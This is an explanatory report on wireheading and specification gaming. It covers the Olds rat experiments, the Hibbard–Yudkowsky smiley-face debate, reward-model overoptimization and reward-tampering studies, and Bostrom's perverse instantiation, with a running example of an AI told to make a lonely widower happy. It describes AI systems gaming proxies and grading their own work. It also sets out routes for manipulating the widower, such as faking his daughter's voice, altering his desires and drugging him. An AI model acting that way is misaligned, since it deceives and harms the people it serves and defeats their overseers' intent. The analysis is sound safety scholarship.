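# Superintelligent AI That Maximizes Human Happiness, and the Wireheading Failure

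## Happiness as an AI's goal, and what wireheading means

Wireheading here means making a person content by acting on their brain, desires or beliefs instead of changing their circumstances. The word goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. Writers on AI safety use it to describe how a very capable machine with a kind goal could fail. Its owners instruct it to make people happy, and the easiest way to do that is to change the people and leave their lives as they are.

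The running example in this report is a retired bus driver, a 74-year-old widower who lives alone. The friends he played cards with on Thursdays have died or moved away, and his daughter, who lives in another city, phones on Sundays. She buys him a household AI, much more capable than any human helper, and gives it one instruction, "Make my father happy." Every evening he rates his day from 0 to 10 so that the AI can tell how well it is doing, and his ratings hover around 3.

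The daughter imagines the AI finding him a new card game or persuading him to go to the lunch club down the road. Whether it does anything like that depends on how it chooses among plans.

### Objectives, proxies and rewards

An objective is the quantity by which a system scores its options, and a maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available plan scores highest, whatever else the plan does. A route planner that minimizes driving time, for example, will send a driver past a school to save forty seconds, because its score doesn't count the children crossing the road. Suppose the daughter's AI is a maximizer whose objective is the evening rating. The lunch club might lift the old man from 3 to 6, or perhaps to 7 in a good month. Any plan that reliably produced a 10 would score higher, and its other effects on him would count only as far as they changed the rating.

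The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the daughter cares about. Most proxies work most of the time. School grades stand in for learning, and students who learn more usually get better grades, but there are other ways to get a good grade. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, mentions students who copy, bribe teachers or break into the school's computers, and teachers who joined in the cheating once their pay depended on the scores. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call the same thing in machines "specification gaming," in which a system finds an unexpected way to maximize its objective that technically satisfies the instruction but violates the intention behind it.

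AI systems are often trained with rewards instead of being given a written objective for choosing plans. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things and receives a number, the reward, after each attempt. Training then makes whatever preceded high rewards more likely. A dog that gets a biscuit for coming when called learns to come, but if it also gets biscuits after whining at the dinner table, it learns to whine. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments. They rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they favor. Like a waiter who adjusts his manner according to his tips, the model can learn to flatter people as well as to serve them.

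Training by reward leaves a system with whatever habits earned reward in the past, and those habits may or may not make it a maximizer, one that searches for the highest possible score. The argument about the retired man is clearest for a true maximizer and gets weaker the less a system resembles one.

### The rats

James Olds was a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University when he found the effect by accident. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account. He and his colleagues were studying a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. The rat could move freely about a large box, and the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A. It kept going back there. By rewarding each step with a small shock, the experimenters could then steer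 it to almost any spot they chose. Next they kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway, with mash at the end of both arms and the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to the halfway point and stopped there every time without going on to the food.

The experimenters then let a rat deliver the current itself by pressing a lever. It pressed about once every five seconds. When they cut the current after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Peter Milner published the finding as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). As quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they described the reward's control over the animal as "extreme", possibly greater than that of any other reward previously used in animal research.

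Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, later recorded rats pressing a lever for brain stimulation as often as 7,000 times an hour at some electrode sites. In one test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to the feet for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

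The experiments establish that a hungry animal can prefer a current through the right spot in its brain to food, and that at some sites animals show no sign of getting enough. Popular retellings usually claim more. Yampolskiy, for example, writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in food, water, sex and sleep and led to early death. The rat that slept after 26 hours does not fit that account, and Olds found that animals with electrodes farther forward in the brain did tire of the current. One that pressed 1,000 times in a single daily hour pressed only 1,000 times in a whole day of free access.

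### Liking and wanting

Lever presses cannot show that the rats were in bliss. Olds wrote that the lever let him translate the strength of an animal's "desire" into a rate of response, and desire is different from enjoyment.

Neuroscientists now separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that popular writing tends to equate with pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds about dopamine. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human infants do, so an experimenter can read liking from the face. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord,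 but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food but liked it no better. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as anyone else does, even when they have become apathetic toward such things.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more and more reactive in vulnerable people, while the pleasure stays level or fades. They cite a study in which cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the one for cocaine.

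Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, concludes that the electrodes in the old rat experiments certainly caused wanting but may not have caused much pleasure. Pulses of current that the rats had done nothing to earn made them suddenly start eating, drinking or mating. He also argues that the brain's circuits for liking are small and fragile, while its circuits for wanting are large and robust. In a rat, each of the known "hotspots" that can amplify pleasure measures about a cubic millimeter. Yampolskiy repeats the common belief that direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible, which is doubtful at best given the evidence since 1954.

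An AI that judged the retired man's happiness by how eagerly he came back for something could give him a craving and record it as joy. A crude copy of the rat experiment would then fail even by the standards of someone who thinks only pleasure matters.

### Two things called wireheading

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 novella about people with pleasure implants. The word later entered discussions of AI, where it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

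In one form of wireheading, the AI is in the rat's position: it interferes with its own reward signal and collects the reward without doing the work. Africa and Ting (2026) produced a small version of this in the laboratory in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two modest language models on three tasks and had the models grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. On the task of summarizing a news story in one sentence, one of the models soon collected a reward of about 0.95 out of 1, while an outside measure put the quality of its summaries at about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, the same model reached about 0.20, a low score that reflected the measured quality of its summaries.

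Africa and Ting also prove why this should happen. They assume that an action that fixes the measurement is always available and always yields the top reward of 1, while honest work yields at most *r*, which is below 1. Since tampering earns the maximum reward forever, the future after an honest step can be no better than the future after tampering. The agent therefore loses at least 1 − *r* with each honest step, however much weight it gives to later rewards. The proof depends most on the assumption that the agent can always tamper and get the top reward.

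In the other meaning of wireheading, the AI puts people in the rat's position. Yampolskiy describes machines that could "wirehead humanity to be perfectly happy with the universe as it is" and so earn their reward for human happiness without any difficult work. He adds that unless something outside the system validates people's values, changing those values to fit the world is as valid a solution as changing the world to fit them.

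From here on, "wireheading" means the wireheading of people, and "reward tampering" means an AI's interference with its own reward signal.

A remedy for reward tampering can fail to prevent wireheading. Africa and Ting found that much of the inflation disappeared when the model no longer controlled the grade. An engineer could likewise lock the evening rating so that the daughter's AI can never edit it. But the old man enters the rating, so he is the measuring instrument, and the AI is with him all day. The arithmetic of the proof then still applies. If honest plans reach at most 7, and some way of altering him gives a 10 every evening, the maximizer loses three points a day by being honest.

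### What the AI should be aiming at

A better instruction than "make him happy" would need an account of wellbeing, the philosophical term for what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is good only as a means, like money. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sorts theories of wellbeing into the usual three families, a division that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984. Each family would give the AI a different target, with a different shortcut for reaching it.

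Hedonism holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person living it. An AI that accepted hedonism would try to increase the old man's pleasure, and the direct way to do that is to act on his brain. If this gave him real pleasure, and not just a craving, a strict hedonist would have trouble naming what he had lost. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment raises the same difficulty.

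On the desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. If a man has wanted friends for decades, an AI can either find him some or get him to stop wanting them. Parfit's wording, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes, partly guards against the second option, because what counts is what would best fulfil the person's desires "throughout his life". The man's past desire for friends would still count after the AI had talked him out of it, though an AI that considered only his present desires would ignore it.

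Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. These goods look like the safest target for an AI because drugging a friendless person does not give him friends. But even if the theory is right, the AI would still have to measure friendship by a proxy. If it counted hours of warm conversation, for example, it could raise the count by having people talk to an invented companion on the telephone.

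### Four routes

The shortcuts open to the daughter's AI come down to four.

- It can produce the outward signs of happiness. It mentions to the old man that his daughter frets whenever a rating falls below 8, and from then on he enters 8s. The famous extreme is a machine that learns to value smiles and fills the world with tiny smiling faces.
- It can act on his brain, with a drug in his tea or an implant. Writers on AI safety often picture this as a dopamine drip, an unlucky choice of chemical given what dopamine seems to do.
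- It can change his desires. Over some months of conversation it persuades him that other people are tiresome and that he never much enjoyed the Thursday game.
- It can change his beliefs. It phones every evening in a copy of his daughter's voice, and writes him letters from a card partner who is dead.

Unlike the other three, the false ratings do not make him content, so strictly speaking they are not wireheading. All four still belong together because a maximizer would choose each one for raising the score, even though it leaves him as alone as before.

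But ordinary help uses the same channels. A doctor who prescribes him an antidepressant acts on his brain. A neighbor who coaxes him into gardening gives him a new desire, and a former colleague who tells him, truthfully, that the depot still talks about him changes a belief and cheers him up. So we can't distinguish kindness from wireheading by the channel alone. It also matters whether the belief is true, whether he agreed to the treatment, and whether he is less alone afterward.

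## Rewarding a machine for smiles

The tiny smiling faces began as an objection to a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves within about a hundred years, and he wanted those machines to love people.

### Hibbard's proposal

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) argues against relying on rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. Laws are always ambiguous, and Hibbard disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to choose what the machine learns from. A designer could make human happiness a reward for the machine, as food is for an animal.

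He would do it in three steps:

1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They "hard-wire" the result, meaning that they fix it in place, as the values of a more complex machine. Signs of happiness then reinforce whatever that machine has just done, and signs of unhappiness discourage it.
3. The complex machine learns to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and its predictions become values too. So can predictions of health and wealth.

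Hibbard warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who gives her energy to whichever child needs it. He did not discuss what would happen if the recognizer from the first step were wrong.

The proposal would replace the retired bus driver's evening rating with a camera and a microphone in his flat. He could no longer enter an 8 to please his daughter, but the AI's reward would still depend on a proxy, which would now be a piece of software.

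### From mannequins to molecules

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the idea on a mailing list in May 2003, and Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers him in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoria drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a goal defined by faces, voices and body language. The design would appear to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

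Hibbard replied the next morning that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of what it does. It would learn to associate happiness with family life, food, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

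Hibbard's example undermines his argument. He has no use for the tape recording because he cares about his wife, and the sound matters to him as a sign of how she is. A machine whose final value was the sound itself would want the recording. Foresight wouldn't help, since a machine that looked further ahead would notice that recordings, unlike people, never fall ill or get bored.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky was circulating a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), and *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes its question about a superintelligence with Hibbard's hard-wired values: "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, later used his own example of an AI told to make people smile.

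### Telling images apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of his argument in *Magical Categories*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. It includes a story that may not be true, and whose source he could not trace. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly sorted another 100 photographs, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

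Hibbard had objected that no superintelligence would mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell the two apart, since a program can compare their images pixel by pixel. Deciding which images show happiness is a different task, because nothing in an image marks it as a case of happiness. Someone has to draw a boundary, and the training examples are the machine's only evidence of where people would draw it.

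That evidence is weak by itself. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for sorting them can give each image either label. Each labeled photograph eliminates the half of the remaining rules that label it wrongly. After a million photographs, an unimaginably large number of rules remain, and exactly half of them label any given image outside the million a smile.

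How a trained system would treat a molecular face depends on its learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some rules over others. The counting argument alone can't predict the result, because it applies equally to an ordinary photograph of a smiling stranger, and trained systems classify many of these correctly. They do so because their biases match people's judgments well enough on pictures like the ones they trained on. The argument does show that a system's good record on ordinary faces isn't enough to infer how it would treat a molecular one.

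The gap might hardly matter for a photo-sorting program, because strange images seldom turn up. A maximizer, though, searches for them, and if the recognizer gives some odd kind of object a very high score, the maximizer will rank that object first. As Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out in *Re: Two draft papers*, trainers can't correct this error beforehand, because a young AI cannot make molecular faces and so they never get the chance to label one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, the reward from a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns.

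### A camera in the kitchen

Suppose engineers train the old man's recognizer on 10,000 video clips of people at home. The happy people in the clips all have upturned lips, and nobody else does. Two rules fit every clip. One counts the minutes in which the man is happy, and the other the minutes in which the camera records upturned lips. The daughter's AI compares four plans by the number of minutes each would earn per day.

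| Plan | Rule 1: he is happy | Rule 2: upturned lips on camera |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him as he is | 10 | 10 |
| Arrange a daily call with his daughter | 40 | 40 |
| Get him to the lunch club | 90 | 90 |
| Tape a photograph of him laughing over the lens | 10 | 1,440 |

Both rules give the same result for the first three plans, so either rule would pass a test that used only those plans. An AI that could only arrange calls and lunches would serve him equally well under either rule. Once it can reach the lens, an AI following the second rule will choose the photograph.

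The pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. How much damage the law does depends on the size of the measure's errors, which a formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes easy to see. It splits a learned reward *r* into a part that tracks what people really accept, *q*, and a spurious part, *s*:

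*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Let α be 0.9, so that the reward is *r* = 0.9*q* + 0.1*s*, and let *q* run from 0 to 1. If *s* also stays between 0 and 1, an AI that picks the plan with the highest *r* loses at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, in *q* compared with the best plan, which is tolerable. Now suppose that *s* has no upper limit. The lunch club, with *q* at 0.7 and *s* at 0.5, scores 0.68. A plan with a *q* of only 0.1 beats it once its *s* passes 5.9, and searching harder from there only makes things worse.

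*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same divide in terms of tails, meaning how often extreme values occur. When the goal has heavier tails than the error, optimizing the proxy keeps improving results on the goal. As the error's tails get heavier, optimizing the proxy becomes useless and eventually harmful. So Hibbard and Yudkowsky were in effect disagreeing about how large a recognizer's errors would be on things nobody had yet made.

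### Hibbard's replies

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had attributed a bad implementation to him, since he had never proposed a network like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognizers more accurate than people, and these would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. He had also changed the design in 2004, so that the machine would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognized would reinforce that learning.

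Hibbard also complained that the scenario was inconsistent. It needs an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human being, and anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. He made his best point in a longer email ten days later, arguing that people understand one another because they classify things in broadly the same way. A sufficiently intelligent machine that is reinforced for agreeing with them, he argued, will learn the consensus, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

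The charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 design, which calls for simple machines to learn what happiness looks like and for engineers then to hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine. Following those instructions would produce a brilliant planner with a crude recognizer of happiness. Hibbard himself rejected the hard-wiring and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he was not sure it had to end badly.

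The 2004 design is harder to dismiss, because the machine uses its full intelligence to learn the boundary. Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, saw no relevant difference. He wrote that if agreement trains the recognizer, tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" may count as agreement. That objection is weaker than the first one, since a machine that kept learning from living people would hear their objections before it had built many speakers. But the design is circular, because the machine's current idea of who is human determines whose agreement counts, and the machine can influence those people. There is also no consensus on cases that nobody has faced. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman on life support whose case divided the public. Labeled pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece would have contained nothing relevant to her case.

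*Magical Categories* ends with a problem that would remain even if the AI recognized smiles perfectly. If Hibbard conveyed exactly what he meant by a smile, a strong enough AI could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start making copies. The error here is the choice of target, as it would be if the old man's AI found a drug that kept him grinning at the camera.

Yudkowsky established that examples do not determine where a category's boundary lies outside the range they cover, and that more computing power alone does not solve this problem. He did not show that a well-trained recognizer would rate molecular smileys above people. Hibbard was right that the scenario of a galaxy full of smileys depends a good deal on the recognizer being crude. He still hoped that a machine able to understand the consensus would also be guided by it, but whether an AI that understands what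 people meant would care about it is a separate question.

### Learned rewards today

Hibbard's first two steps resemble RLHF, in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a second model to score well with it. Researchers can therefore measure what happens as they optimize the second model more strongly for that score.

Testing this with human judges would take an enormous number of ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human public. The study trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized answers against the proxies. At first both scores rose, but past a certain point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger models trained against the proxy over-optimized by about as much as smaller ones,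 so there was no sign that more capable models avoid the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that bigger proxies and more data reduced the effect, which gives some support to Hibbard's faith in better recognizers, but they did not eliminate it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. For each proxy, they generated up to 8,192 answers to a question, kept the one the proxy scored highest, and recorded the highest gold score that this selection reached. That peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this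 formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the achievable gain by about 1.4.

The same law implies that the distance training moves a model from its starting behavior should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going further risks over-optimization. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human judges, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same reservation about the 2022 study, whose "ground truth" was itself a model. These experiments also concern answers to chat prompts, where a bad answer leads only to a low score.

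Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove theorems about the extreme case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it does much worse than an agent acting at random, which is useless but harmless. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. That minimum grows as 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. In a complicated world *p* is tiny because most exact outcomes are out of reach, so the designer has to specify many acceptable alternatives. For a coding agent, they guess that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe.

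Their result answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction, since in their model the agent's competence causes the catastrophe. A weak agent with the same faulty objective does no great harm, and one of just the right strength does some good. But the main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, the same assumption that made the count of image rules so alarming. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between them. How far a real system generalizes from ordinary smiles to strange ones is an empirical question that neither theorem settles.

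The proofs also cover only objectives that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid the problem by continuing to learn what people want while it acts, which is close to the change Hibbard made in 2004. There is a little evidence on how well this works for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round.

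## Acting directly on the brain

Suppose engineers fix the camera in the kitchen so that the daughter's AI scores the old man's actual happiness. A photograph over the lens or a forced grin no longer raises the score. But the lunch club is still only one way to make him happy, and some of the others act on his brain and leave the rest of his life unchanged.

### The humanoids

Jack Williamson wrote a story about this, "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science-Fiction, 1947), seven years before Olds and Milner published their rat experiments. A man named Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. A competitor arrives with far better ones, the humanoids, small black machines that share a single brain on a distant planet. One visits his office, explains that humanoids "exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind", and asks him to sign over his business. When he refuses,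 it tells him he has no real choice. Driving home, he runs a stop light, and the officer who catches up with him is another humanoid. It explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel.

According to Troynovant's review *Perfect Servants*, the humanoids also forbid cooking, because of the sharp tools and hot surfaces, and novels, because they concern unhappy people in danger. When people find this unbearable, the humanoids operate on their brains. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. He comes back from surgery with no memory of his earlier life and says that he is happy. At the end, Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do. In *The Humanoids* (1949), the novel Williamson based on the story, the robots also use a drug, which wipes the mind of the hero's wife after she complains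 of boredom.

The humanoids resort to surgery because their instructions require them to make people happy while keeping them safe, and safety rules out most of what people enjoy. An operation makes people happy without exposing them to everyday dangers such as cooking. The humanoids' rule against injuring people doesn't stop them, presumably because they count the operation as care.

### The dopamine drip

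In a 2012 article in the *New Yorker*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure might "consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". He compared such a machine to a genie that gives people what they ask for instead of what they want.

A literal dopamine drip would be a poor way to produce pleasure. Hospitals give dopamine by drip to raise blood pressure, and very little of it passes from the blood into the brain. Any that did would probably drive wanting more than liking. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) locates the pleasure hotspots in the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, and in a few other regions. A machine that aimed at pleasure would stimulate those instead, so Marcus's worry doesn't depend on his choice of drug.

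### Patching the wish

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". The AI satisfies the goal as stated but defeats the intention of the people who set it. Bostrom works through a series of goals, each amended to block the failure of the one before. John Danaher goes through them in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

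| Goal | What the programmers picture | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Make people smile | Funny jokes | Paralyzes their facial muscles in a permanent grin |
| Make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles | Funny jokes | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make people happy | Better lives | Puts electrodes in their pleasure centers and keeps them on a "bliss loop" |

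When programmers first amend the goal to ban a method, the AI moves to the next easiest one, which does the same thing a little further up the nerve. Programmers can only ban methods they have thought of. Danaher explains that people's instincts and upbringing stop certain methods from occurring to them, and that a machine may lack those filters. Bostrom considers his examples a small sample and suspects that people cannot imagine some of the others.

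The second amendment is an improvement because it changes the AI's target to happiness. Paralyzing a man's face does not make him happier, so the AI no longer has a reason to do it. But his happiness depends on what happens in his brain, so the AI can now take a shortcut by acting on his brain directly.

The daughter could keep adding rules. If she forbids electrodes, the AI puts a drug in her father's tea. If she forbids drugs too, it stimulates his brain with magnets from outside the skull. If she then forbids anything that alters his brain, she also rules out the lunch club, because a pleasant lunch alters his brain. She needs a rule that separates ordinary causes of happiness from shortcuts to it, which she was unable to state from the start.

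One participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, thought such worries overdone. He proposed the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it "from going on as usual". He argued that no perverse plan can satisfy that goal, and that an AI that couldn't understand "disturbing" couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. He is right that a single broad condition can ban many methods at once, but this one suits paperclips better than happiness, because the daughter wants a large change of the right kind in her father's life, not for it to go on as usual.

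Bostrom also doubts that a programmer could write down the goal. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses. Defining happiness as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only replaces one undefined term with several others. Developers now mostly train systems on examples and ratings instead of writing the goal by hand, but they still face the problem of the molecular smiley faces.

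### What a point of happiness costs

Bostrom's AI chooses paralysis over jokes because jokes take more work. Muehlhauser and Helm make the same argument on a larger scale. They suggest that a machine meant to satisfy people's desires would probably do better by rewiring everyone to be content lying on the ground than by building and maintaining a planet-wide utopia. They give no figures, but an invented town can illustrate the comparison.

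The town buys the daughter's AI for all its lonely pensioners. Each of them starts at 3 out of 10, the budget is $2,000 per person per year, and the AI maximizes the total number of points gained. It can improve their lives, which for each person costs $500 for the first point (regular phone calls), $1,000 for the second (the lunch club, with transport), $2,000 for the third and $4,000 for the fourth. A fifth point isn't possible this way at any price. It can instead develop a brain implant. The research costs $1 million, and each implant then costs $1,000 and raises its wearer to 10.

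| Pensioners | Budget | Points from better lives | Points from implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | 225 | 0 |
| 600 | $1,200,000 | 1,350 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | $2,000,000 | 2,250 | 7,000 |

With 100 pensioners, the AI has too few resources for the research, so it uses everything it has to improve their lives. With 600, it gives 200 people the implant and does nothing for the other 400, because that yields more points than helping everyone, though only 50 more. With 1,000, it gives everyone an implant, which yields three times as many points as improving their lives could.

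The AI has the same goal in every row, and only the size of the town changes. Cheaper research would have the same effect as a larger town. If the town had first tried the AI on a single street, residents would have seen phone calls and lunches and concluded that the AI was kind.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the implant delivers a 10. If it produced mostly craving and raised happiness by only half a point, the town of 1,000 would gain 500 points, and the lunch club would do much better. Berridge's reading of the old experiments suggests that a crude electrode would perform about that poorly. But a much more capable AI could look for a better implant, and the more people it served, the more it could spend on the search.

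The town might instead ask for enough happiness rather than the maximum. Suppose it wants everyone to reach 7 as cheaply as possible. Better lives would cost $7.5 million for 1,000 people and implants $2 million, so the AI still chooses implants. If the target is 5, better lives cost only $1.5 million and the AI chooses them, but implants become cheaper once the town has more than 2,000 pensioners.

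Bostrom also doubts such targets, as Danaher notes in the IEET article, because an AI can never be completely certain that it has met one and so always has some reason to do more. Even if the designers accept 95 percent certainty, the AI may reach it by a route no person would have chosen. A participant in the reading group replied that people settle for good enough on many goals at once, as the economist Herbert Simon observed, and that a sensibly designed machine would do the same. This is good advice, but designers don't have to follow it.

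### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm also imagine an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone suggests. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders to the letter. The genie can use methods that nobody expects, and it takes its principles literally, without common sense to fill the gaps.

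Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. If someone gives a superintelligent AI this theory to follow, what the AI does depends on how that person defined pleasure.

One definition of pleasure comes from neuroscience. In the account that Muehlhauser and Helm follow, a sensation such as a sweet taste becomes pleasant only when a hotspot in the brain adds a "pleasure gloss" to it through extra neural activity. The genie could apply the maximum gloss to every sensation, so that people went about their lives as before but a burnt hand felt as good as a warm bath. It could also redesign their brains to put all the gloss on a single experience that is easy to provide, such as Muehlhauser and Helm's example of lying immobile on the ground.

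A broader definition would count any reward signal as pleasure, whether it occurs in a brain or in a computer. Human beings would then be an inefficient way to produce pleasure, since most of a human body does other things. The genie could produce more by turning all available matter into copies of the smallest mind that can have a pleasant experience, each repeating its best experience in an endless loop. Nobody knows whether such minds would feel anything. If they didn't, the genie would have repeated the mistake of the molecular smiley faces, filling the universe with objects that met the definition but felt nothing.

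Muehlhauser and Helm use the genie to draw out intuitions, without claiming to know exactly what such a machine would do. The intuition here is that a universe of identical pleasant moments has lost nearly everything people care about. Yudkowsky, quoted in the IEET article, attributes that loss to small omissions from human values. He imagines aliens who share almost all human values but are much harder to bore, and who might use most of their computing power to replay one perfect experience with tiny variations.

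### Was the goal misread, or was it wrong?

The frozen smile and the bliss loop are different mistakes, though they can look alike. The programmers in the frozen smile scenario wanted happiness but gave the AI a goal about faces, so a better statement of what they meant would have prevented the disaster. In the bliss loop, the AI may have understood happiness perfectly well and produced a great deal of it.

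The daughter could tell which mistake she has made by looking at her father in bed with the implant, knowing for certain that his happiness is real and will last. If she says, "That isn't what I meant by happy," the AI misread her, and a better definition of happiness could help. If she says, "I suppose he is happy, but I wanted him to have a life," then happiness was never all she wanted for him, and no definition of it will help.

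Hibbard thought a better definition of happiness would be enough. In June 2006 he described a superintelligence that recognizes human emotions as accurately as any person and learns what gives each individual lasting happiness. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, replied that it would find people's pleasure centers and "just leave them on". Hibbard answered that the goal should be "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". Powell replied that pleasure centers left on permanently are long-term satisfaction, and that if they weren't, the machine could stimulate the "satisfaction centers" instead.

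Powell was right about duration, since an implant that works for twenty years certainly counts as long-term. But Hibbard had more than duration in mind. He wrote that people see life satisfaction in those who are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation, but not in someone whose pleasure centers are always on. The machine would learn to judge as people do. This rules out the implant, but it changes the goal. Love and work are now required as well as pleasure, which is close to an objective-list theory. The machine would still judge those goods by a proxy, the way people express them.

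Powell's other complaint was that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine was designed only to make them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. If the old man refused the implant, that would presumably settle the matter for Powell, but Hibbard's machine would count the refusal as evidence about his happiness, which other evidence could outweigh.

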